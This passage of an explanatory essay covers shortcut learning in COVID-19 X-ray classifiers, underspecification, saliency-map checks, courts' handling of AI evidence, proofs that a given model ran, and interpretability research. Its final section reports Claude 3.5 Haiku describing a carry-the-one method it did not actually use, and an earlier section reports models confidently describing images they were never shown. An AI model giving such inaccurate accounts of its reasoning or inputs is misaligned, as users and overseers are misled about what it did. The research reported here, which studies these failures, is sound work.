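These edits involved only a few images, but a broader experiment supports what they showed. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. The network changed the lungs in the way COVID-19 does, so the images did contain a genuine signal, but it also frequently changed the markers and the image borders. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their classifiers' performance.

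*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a common shortcut for another disease, pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. A network that detects drains will score well on a collection with many treated patients, but it will miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

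### Why the held-out test missed the shortcuts

Suppose half of the X-rays in a collection show COVID-19, and every positive X-ray has one style of marker while every negative one has another. Suppose also that the signs in the lungs are faint, so a network using only the lungs is right 80% of the time. A new hospital uses one style of marker for everyone, and half of its patients have COVID-19.

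| What the network uses | Held-out images from the same sources | Images from the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The marker | 100% | 50% |
| The lungs | 80% | 80% |

The useless network scores highest on the held-out test. Testing more images from the same sources wouldn't help, because those images have the same markers, and the 3/n rule would give an upper limit on the failure rate only for images like them. Training also tends to produce networks that use the marker, because using it improves the score most.

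External validation, a test on data from a different source, can reveal the problem. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) examined in detail 61 of that year's papers on COVID-19 models for X-rays and CT scans. Forty-seven had used only internal tests. Thirteen reported external tests, but in one of them the "external" data were part of the training data. The reviewers found a high risk of bias in 54 of the papers and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. The published version counts 62 papers and reaches the same conclusion.

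Several collections used X-rays of children as the negative examples and adults as the positive ones. Michael Roberts said in a University of Cambridge summary that the only useful thing such a model could do was tell children from adults. The reviewers' verdict shows that none of the papers gave a hospital good enough reason to use its model, though it doesn't show that every model would have failed in one.

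Developers can also search the data for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. These classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Such a search cannot rule out shortcuts that nobody thought to look for.

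### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

With the markers, the shortcut scores better than the intended rule, so repeated training runs tend to find it. In other cases two rules score the same and training can arrive at either, as with the two exclusive-or networks that agreed on the four training cases but not on some other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The builders then can't tell from the test score which of these models they have.

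Repeating the same training with different random starting weights showed the effect. Fifty networks trained this way to classify everyday photographs averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, 24 times as large.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks had similar scores on the standard test but differed more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. There were only 287 of these images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, and scores vary more on a smaller sample. But they estimated that sampling alone would produce so large a difference in spread less than 1% of the time. Two of the networks had nearly the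 same calibration as each other on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

The results for ten networks that classify skin conditions were less clear. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but type IV, on a six-point scale, was the only one for which sampling was an unlikely explanation. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

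Underspecification makes it harder to audit published work. Only 13 of the 61 papers in the COVID-19 review came with code, and only seven of those included trained weights. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave said that researchers share instructions for making a model, and that randomness in training can produce a range of models from the same instructions. His team therefore built and audited hundreds of models. Their results are good evidence about the models these instructions produce, but a hospital with its own version would still have to test it.

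Underspecification can also be useful. If several networks are equally accurate on the standard test, builders can choose the one that does best on images from unfamiliar cameras without losing accuracy on the standard test. They then need images from yet another camera to check the choice.

### Heat maps

If a test score can't distinguish a good rule from a shortcut, it seems natural to check which parts of the input the network used. A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel by how strongly it influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. For the exclusive-or network at (1, 1), a small increase in either input lowers the output by the same amount, so the map is (−1, −1).

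*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing such methods by replacing the trained weights with random ones and drawing the map again. A map that looks the same afterwards cannot explain what the network learned. If the −2 in the exclusive-or network becomes 0.5, the map changes to (1.5, 1.5), so it depends on the weights. In image networks, gradient maps also changed, as did those of Grad-CAM, a popular method that marks the regions that raised the score for a given answer. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

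A method called Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Its maps of a bird still showed the bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the image itself. The positive and negative values, however, were scrambled. DeGrave and colleagues used an extension of this method, but their conclusion is still sound because they used the maps only to find suspicious features, then edited those features and measured the effect.

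*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check's result depends on the task. On images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for a random network than for the trained one. Failing the original check therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless on every task.

Passing the randomisation check doesn't prove that a saliency map is useful in a hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the same American hospital as in DeGrave's first collection, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. They found that the networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the check, then tested whether the maps could warn a doctor that a particular answer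 was wrong. For each map, they divided the share of the heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If a map focused mostly on the chest were a sign of a correct answer, correct answers should have had higher ratios.

The ratio rarely helped detect errors, and adding it to a network's own confidence never improved detection by more than a negligible amount. For one of the networks, correct answers had slightly less concentrated maps than errors did at the original hospital but more concentrated ones in Hanoi, so a warning system tuned at the first site became worse at the second. Confidence was a better guide. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings this network reported were false alarms. Keeping the half in which it was most confident reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%.

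The ratio is a crude measure because a chest drain lies inside the chest, so a heat map centred on it would look fine. But a doctor glancing at a heat map makes much the same judgement. Heat maps seem more useful for finding shortcuts that affect many images than for catching individual errors. Someone can test a suspected shortcut by editing the images.

Editing X-rays can also reveal shortcuts without a map. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds a single disease to a normal chest X-ray. This also changed every tested classifier's predictions for unrelated diseases. For example, adding fluid in the lungs altered the predicted probability of a hernia. Some of these changes may come from flaws in the artificial images, but a doctor would not expect most of them.

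### Language models that answer without the image

Many language models now accept images, and developers often measure their medical skill with multiple-choice questions about X-rays, skin photographs and microscope slides. An easy check is to ask the same questions without the images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5 and five other models, on questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did it with open models on six collections of questions.

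| Questions | Models | With image | Without image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | Gu and colleagues |
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | Gu and colleagues |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | Gu and colleagues |
| Six collections | 13 open-model set-ups | 62.6% | 54.0% | Wang and colleagues |

A model can score well without the image and without taking a shortcut, because many questions describe the patient's age and symptoms, which a doctor would use too. The 175 NEJM questions are stronger evidence of a shortcut, because clinicians agreed that nobody could answer them from the text, which was often only a request for the diagnosis. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, the score expected from guessing. It had probably been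 relying on familiar combinations of options or on questions it had seen in training.

Wang and colleagues found cues in the wording of some questions, where the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When they evened out the lengths but kept the medical content, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. They also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer such cues, and models that weren't shown the image answered only 5% of them correctly. That is worse than guessing, so the way the researchers selected the questions probably explains part of the drop.

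Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers then trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on the text of a large set of chest X-ray questions. On held-out questions from the same set, it beat the leading models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists. A high score on that test is therefore not evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

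These results don't show that the models ignore images. In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used the new image in many cases. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested four models on 60 Italian questions and found that their reliance on the image varied. Most stayed surprisingly accurate when given the wrong image.

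The leading models in these experiments date from 2025. Newer models may well read images better, but a higher score on the same questions would not prove it.

### Validation without explanation

Many people argue that medicine doesn't need explanations if the evidence of performance is good enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. By the same reasoning, tests at many hospitals, followed by clinical trials, could show that an opaque model helps patients. The COVID-19 case gives some support to this view, which is reliabilism applied to medicine. The networks performed worse in Valencia, and a hospital could have seen this without a heat map and rejected them on that basis alone.

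In external validation on the findings the sites had in common, the networks of Chapagai and colleagues ranked patients almost as well at Stanford as at the original hospital, and better in Hanoi, perhaps because the labels there were more accurate. But the networks also needed a threshold, the score above which they report a disease. With the original threshold, one network detected 42% of the cases of fluid in the lungs at the original hospital but only one of 121 at Stanford. It still ranked most Stanford patients with fluid above those without it, but its scores had shifted. A hospital can correct this by setting its own threshold if it has enough labelled X-rays from its own patients.

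An external test can still miss a shortcut that works in both the training and test data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed through the body from the front or the back, at both old and new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network can gain accuracy at both by detecting men. The differences in patient position also appeared in both the American and Spanish collections, so some of the performance that remained in Valencia may have come from shortcuts.

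A trial comes closer to measuring what matters, which is whether patients do better when doctors use the model. Even if they do, a model that relies on a shortcut, such as a marker on the X-ray, may work throughout the trial and then fail when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Researchers can't predict this failure from the trial's results unless they know that the model depends on the marker.

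The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that when a model fails to help people understand a phenomenon, the obstacle is often "link uncertainty", a lack of outside evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. One of her examples is a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance can be a sign of cancer, so the network can support understanding even though it is opaque. A similar network said to detect sexual orientation from faces lacks such evidence, so it doesn't support understanding in the same way, although the two are about equally opaque.

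This argument has a gap, because outside evidence about a disease supports a model only if the model uses the signs that the evidence is about. Radiologists had good evidence that COVID-19 changes the lungs, but the COVID-19 networks mostly used something else. The melanoma example is also less secure than it looks, since D'Amour and colleagues describe another skin-cancer network that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious moles.

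Sullivan largely accepts this point in the later paper *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, but adds that people must also verify that an explanation accurately describes how the model works, and that higher stakes call for more of both kinds of evidence. Heat maps of the sexual-orientation network, for example, highlighted make-up and hair style, which undermined the claim that the network had found something in the shape of faces. Sullivan's argument concerns what people can understand with a model, so it doesn't rule out using an opaque model that a trial has shown to be safe.

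### Updates

Distribution shift also happens within a single hospital. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives the examples of new record-keeping software, a wealthier population moving into the area, and a celebrity's illness that prompts many more people to seek a diagnosis. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but the old model's track record then no longer directly supports the new one, as with a new version of AlphaFold.

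Suppose the old model diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly and the new one 930. The new model might get 860 of those 900 right, along with 70 that the old model got wrong. It is better overall, but it makes 40 mistakes that the old one did not. Developers can measure how well the two models agree with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps, here 860 of 900, or about 96%. A doctor who has learned when to rely on the old model may trust the new one in the 40 cases where it is now wrong. Hatherley cites evidence that the joint performance of people and models can drop sharply after an update, until the users adjust.

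Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for the inability to say why two versions of a classifier give different answers for the same patient. At best, a heat map explains one version at a time. Underspecification adds to the difficulty, because two versions with the same score on the standard test may behave differently on images from a new camera.

A hospital could keep a fixed set of edited X-rays, with swapped markers or erased drains, and test every new version of a classifier on it within minutes. This would catch a known shortcut if it returned, but not a new one. A clinical trial might catch more, but it takes far longer, and developers may release several updates before it ends. If the hospital keeps using the version that was tested, the trial's results still apply to the model, but the hospital's patients and equipment keep changing.

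## What courts require of evidence produced by an opaque model

Unlike a hospital, which can test a classifier on its own patients before relying on it, a court often has to decide whether to rely on a single output about an event nobody can repeat. The party offering that output also wants to win the case. On 29 March 2024, in State of Washington v. Puloka, a trial judge refused to let a jury see phone video that the defence had enhanced with an AI tool. Lawyers widely regard this decision as the first American ruling of its kind.

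### Pixels that the camera did not record

Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder over a 2021 shooting at a sports bar. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on a phone, and the original video was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The defence said that Puloka had tried to calm the situation and then fired in self-defence, and it wanted to show the jury a sharper version of the video.

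The video was blurred and had a low resolution. Enlarging it means replacing each pixel with several, whose values the recording does not determine. Suppose the camera recorded a brightness of 100 for one pixel. Four new pixels of 100 would fit the recording, but so would two of 40 and two of 160, which also average 100 and might look like the edge of a dark object. Ordinary software fills in the new pixels by a fixed rule, such as averaging the neighbours, which an expert can state and the other side can repeat. A trained model fills in whatever usually accompanied such patches in its training videos. The result is poor evidence of whether a particular blurred hand was holding something, though it may be good enough for a film.

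The defence's expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, had used Topaz Video AI, a commercial program popular with film-makers. According to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines sports bar*, he testified that it added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. He had worked with video since 1993 but acknowledged that he had no forensic training. The state called Grant Fredericks, a forensic video analyst, and prosecutors argued that the tool had predicted images instead of showing what the camera recorded. Topaz Labs strongly advises against using its AI for legal purposes.

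Washington courts apply the Frye test, under which a new scientific method must be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. The tool had many users in film, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports that the judge, Leroy McCullough, held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. He wrote, as quoted by Gizmodo, that the tool used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He also expected the video to muddle the eyewitness testimony and lead to a time-consuming "trial within a trial" about the software.

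Under the Frye test, a judge can rule on a model without understanding it, by relying on people who have tested it. The outcome then depends largely on which community the judge chooses, much as AlphaFold's record looks different for single proteins and for antibodies. McCullough seems right not to have relied on film-makers, because they have no reason to check whether an added edge was really there. The jury also lost little from the ruling, since it could still watch the original video.

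### Secret code and trained weights

Criminal courts had already dealt with software that was opaque because it was secret. When a sample contains DNA from several people, analysts use programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the measurements are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. People wrote the rules in these programs, so anyone with the source code can look up, for example, how a program treats a faint signal that may be noise.

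In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court held that a murder defendant's experts were entitled to examine TrueAllele's source code, under an order protecting its secrecy. The developer had said that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The court still ordered access, noting that outside reviewers had found errors in the code of similar programs.

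William Thompson, who studies forensic evidence, described in 2023 a federal case in which two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, had analysed the same DNA sample. Both results supported the hypothesis that the suspect had not contributed to the sample, but STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave ratios between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson compared the results for each stretch of DNA and traced the difference to the programs' modelling assumptions and their thresholds for counting a signal.

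The remedy in Pickett would achieve less with a trained model. If two neural networks disagreed this much, an expert could not tell from their weights which assumption was responsible. Access would still help, because the defence could edit the input and rerun the model, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays.

### A rule for machine evidence without an expert

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in American federal courts. The party that calls an expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. An expert who relies on an AI tool must also show that the tool is reliable.

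The rule does not clearly apply if no expert testifies. For example, Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports law professor Jeffrey Bellin's view that no federal rule squarely prevents a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a person (National Law Review, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). It exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

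The committee that drafted the rule received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026).

Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee, for example, that police may not need an expert to copy a phone's contents, but if they then use an AI tool to infer who is connected to whom, the tool is doing an expert's work. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to leave out the expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, as replying that "the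 status quo already allows this".

The Department of Justice opposed any rule, saying that the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could already demand an expert when they needed one. Others objected that the wording was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated, and the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, worried about location data and surveillance footage. There was also concern that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts the rule would require.

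The committee rewrote the rule in response to the objection about breadth. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition still seems to include route planners, so the draft exempts facts that courts accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps. The Department of Justice's point about timing is harder to dismiss, because few of the committee's examples involve a jury hearing an opaque model's conclusion. In Gatlin v. Welle, for example, a man sued the police after a false facial-recognition match led to his arrest and jailing, but the match itself never reached a trial.

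### Explanation or testing

The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. According to its explanatory note, the judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But the party offering the result could overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and show, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

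If courts demanded an explanation of how the weights produced each output, almost all evidence from large trained models would depend on this exception. Test results would then decide most cases, as reliabilists would recommend. The note lists what judges should consider, including whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether the tests resembled the case, and whether independent evaluators had access to the system. These questions matter more than a low error rate, since even the COVID-19 classifiers had low error rates on their held-out images.

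Legal scholars disagree about whether testing alone is enough to justify admitting AI evidence. A memorandum in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) quotes Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, who would admit such evidence only if the underlying method is transparent. They cite a network that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept good independent tests instead, though they found none for generative AI that would satisfy a court. They borrow a question from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook: would you rather trust a new aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights? By the 3/n rule, 100 flights without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 3%, far higher than passengers would accept. People trust airliners because they have much longer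 safety records and because engineers understand how they fly.

In recent rulings under the existing rules, judges have asked for both kinds of support. In Matter of Weber (2024), an expert had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, but could not remember his prompt or explain how Copilot worked. The New York court entered the same prompt into Copilot more than once, got a different value each time, and found the calculations untrustworthy. In Jackson v. NuVasive (2025), a federal court in Delaware excluded an expert who had valued patents with two software tools. He could not explain how one of them arrived at its scores. He understood how the other worked, but gave no reason why its inputs, such as the number of inventors on a patent, should indicate what the patent was worth. Even for a tool he understood, he needed evidence connecting its output to the fact in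 dispute, which is the kind of evidence Sullivan asks for.

Rule 707 has stalled. The committee held back the revised draft in May 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at a meeting in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). In the rule's absence, Bellin would apply hearsay law, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because its usual remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, which is impossible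 with a model.

### Origin and accuracy

Rule 702 concerns whether a conclusion is reliable. Authenticity is a separate question of whether an item is what a party says it is, such as the output of a particular program. The standard for authenticity is much lower, because the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. For computer output, a written certificate can replace a witness. The other side may still object that the information is unreliable, according to the official note on such certificates.

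Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authenticity and reliability, because it lets a party authenticate an output by describing the process behind it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses this criticism of the wording and a warning that repealing the rule could cause problems for simpler machine evidence.

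United States v. Gafford (2025) shows how little the provision can require. A woman had mailed herself an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, and traced it to the address of a man accused of stealing mail. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested it by mailing one to her brother. An appeals court found this sufficient. A single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% by the usual statistical bound. AirTags have a far longer record than one test, so the result is probably right, but the same reasoning would be dangerous for a little-known model.

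In United States v. Gogic, also from 2025, a judge asked for more. Prosecutors in a drug case offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted, and defence experts said that AI had probably helped to create the spreadsheets. The prosecutors' certificate established only that someone had copied the files from a police storage device, not what had happened to the messages before that. The judge excluded the spreadsheets unless the prosecutors could provide further evidence of their accuracy.

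Questions about where evidence came from also arise when experts use chatbots. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil ordered one side to hand over the prompts its expert had used. The prompts would at least show the other side what the expert asked, but the order is on hold pending review.

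### Proving which model ran

A cryptographic proof can establish an output's origin more firmly than a certificate can. For example, a company that keeps its model secret can prove to a court that an output came from the version that passed an independent test, without revealing the weights.

A toy model with two secret weights, 7 and 3, shows how a company can let others check an output without publishing its weights. The model computes 7·x1 + 3·x2. Before any dispute, the company divides 2^7 and 2^3 by 101 and publishes the remainders, 27 and 8. These remainders, called commitments, tie the company to its weights without stating them. For the inputs 2 and 5, the company reports an output of 29. Anyone can check this by dividing 27² × 8⁵ and 2^29 by 101. Both leave a remainder of 59, because 27 and 8 stand in for 2^7 and 2^3, and (2^7)² × (2^3)⁵ = 2^29. If the company had reported 30, the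 second remainder would have been 17, and the check would have failed.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trying one exponent after another. Real schemes use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this, and they mix in random values so that nobody can confirm a guess. A proof for a whole neural network then goes roughly as follows:

1. The company publishes a commitment to all the weights.
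2. It runs the model on the agreed input and commits to every intermediate value.
3. It expresses each step of the computation as conditions on these values. For a unit that computes h = max(0, z), the conditions are that h and h − z are not negative and that h·(h − z) = 0.
4. The checker chooses a random multiplier for each equation, and the company shows that the equations still balance when multiplied by these numbers and added together. If a step is wrong, the sum balances for only one value of that step's multiplier, which the checker is very unlikely to have chosen. Similar methods cover the conditions that a value is not negative.

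The company does all this with the hidden values, so the checker learns nothing about the weights beyond what the output reveals. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.

Such proofs take a long time to produce. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, while the run takes about a second on a good graphics processor. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes. Proving has probably become faster since then. A 15-minute wait would be trivial in a murder trial but is far too long for a service that answers millions of questions a day. These systems also calculate with whole numbers, so developers first have to round the model, and the proof covers the rounded version.

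Even a perfect proof of this kind would not have helped Puloka. It could have shown that Topaz's model produced a particular edge, which nobody disputed, but not that the edge was there on the night of the shooting. A company could also prove that its committed model classified 98% of a fixed set of images correctly, which would prevent it from testing one model and selling another. That proof would not show whether those images resemble the ones in the case.

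### Compressed models that nobody can rebuild

If the weights are public, anyone can rerun the model to check its output, without cryptography. But people who run language models on their own computers usually download a compressed copy, in which each weight is rounded to one of a few values. The original developer may have digitally signed the full-size weights, which shows who published them and that nobody has changed them since. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this signature does not cover the compressed copy, which usually comes from somebody else. That person can sign the copy too, but the signature would be just as valid if the copy contained a hidden change. To confirm that a copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

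In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded collections of compressed models in the common GGUF format on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Two contained no model file. None of the other 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression with certainty. The source material was available for 148 of them, but none recorded the full software and hardware settings, for which the format has no field. By comparison, independent rebuilders can reproduce more than 96% of the software packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

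The result of 0 out of 198 describes what publishers record, and someone who guesses the missing settings may be able to reproduce many of the files. Liu and Tsai tried this with four of the collections. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the main compressed files. After they supplied two missing details, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. One detail was whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. A setting that removed this difference on all the machines they tested made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text, so publishers could fix much of the problem with little loss of performance. But even a perfect match would not reveal whether somebody had tampered with the weights before compression.

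### Two rivals and one experiment

To measure a model's accuracy, a court or a buyer has to compare its outputs with the truth, and each comparison may need an expensive experiment. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) write that existing methods for verifying computations seem ill-suited to this task, even when the model's code is available. They propose using two rival experts, at least one of whom is honest, to find out which of two models is more accurate.

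In the simplest version, the checker draws random cases and sends them to both experts. Each expert reports the models' outputs and the true answers. If the reports differ, the checker tests one disputed value and from then on accepts everything from the expert who was right about it. One test is enough because the honest expert never gives a wrong value.

To measure error rates to within one percentage point, the checker needs on the order of 10,000 cases. An earlier method that used a single untrusted expert required the checker to obtain about 100 true answers independently, but with two rival experts the checker needs only one. The other experiments are still necessary, but the experts can do them.

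Random cases are of little use when two good models rarely differ. Canetti and colleagues therefore also show how the experts can help the checker sample only cases on which the models disagree, while letting the checker catch a biased sample. In the basic setting, the chosen model's error rate is then almost certainly no more than, say, 1.01 times the better model's. The experts' work can grow exponentially with the size of the input, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this.

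The procedure finds the better of two models, but even that one may be too inaccurate to use. The checker also has to choose representative cases whose true answers can be looked up. Nobody can film the shooting in Puloka's case again at a higher resolution, but experts could lower the resolution of sharp videos of other scenes, enhance them with the tool and compare the results with the originals.

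A trial also relies on opposing parties to expose each other's errors, which works only if both can afford to examine the model. Comments on Rule 707 raised this concern about poorer litigants.

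## How a language model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

A language model asked how it reached an answer will usually give a clear and plausible account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared one such account with the computation behind the answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released in October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers had traced the computation inside the model and found that it used a different method.

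### Two paths to 95

Haiku computes the sum along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other path finds only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. If "near 92" means within five of 92, the sum lies between 87 and 97, and the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

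The model's own account was partly right, because it does use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. It has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as children do. But neither path carries a 1. The rough estimate replaces the carry, and the researchers found no step that adds 3, 5 and 1.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. Training adjusted the model's weights until it got sums right, whatever method it used. The model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it by carrying the 1. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, calls such learned strategies "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

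### How the researchers traced the paths

A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so nobody can give it a useful label. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a more readable network to stand in for part of the model. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and layers that process the information at each position. The new network replaces those processing layers.

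It has 30 million units, called features. Researchers trained it to reproduce the original model's intermediate results while using few features at a time. The sparse autoencoders in the next section use the same idea. On average, about 235 features are active for each token. Because each feature is rarely active, many respond to one recognisable thing, and researchers can label them by reading the texts that activate them.

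For addition, the researchers could check what a feature responds to more thoroughly than by reading text samples. They gave the model all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for "6 plus 9" appears as a regular grid of points. The plots also exposed mistakes, such as a "6 plus 9" feature that the researchers had interpreted from text alone as "the sum ends in 5".

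The model needs features for particular pairs of digits because of how features combine their inputs. A feature adds up a contribution from each of the two numbers and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose one feature were active for every pair that makes 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions from those two pairs add up to the same total as those from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of these wrong pairs would exceed the threshold too. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, much as the exclusive-or network needed hidden units.

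The researchers then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. The strength of each arrow is the activity of the source multiplied by the weight of the connection. In the exclusive-or network at (1, 1), for example, h1 is 2 with a weight of 1 and h2 is 1 with a weight of −2, so the arrows to the output are +2 and −2, which cancel. In a language model, even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the weak ones, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. People then group similar features by hand.

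An attribution graph describes the stand-in model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity of features inside Haiku. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed, the rough estimate hardly changed, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12. The model answered 91, and the researchers warn against giving the exact digits much weight. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path, as the graph predicted.

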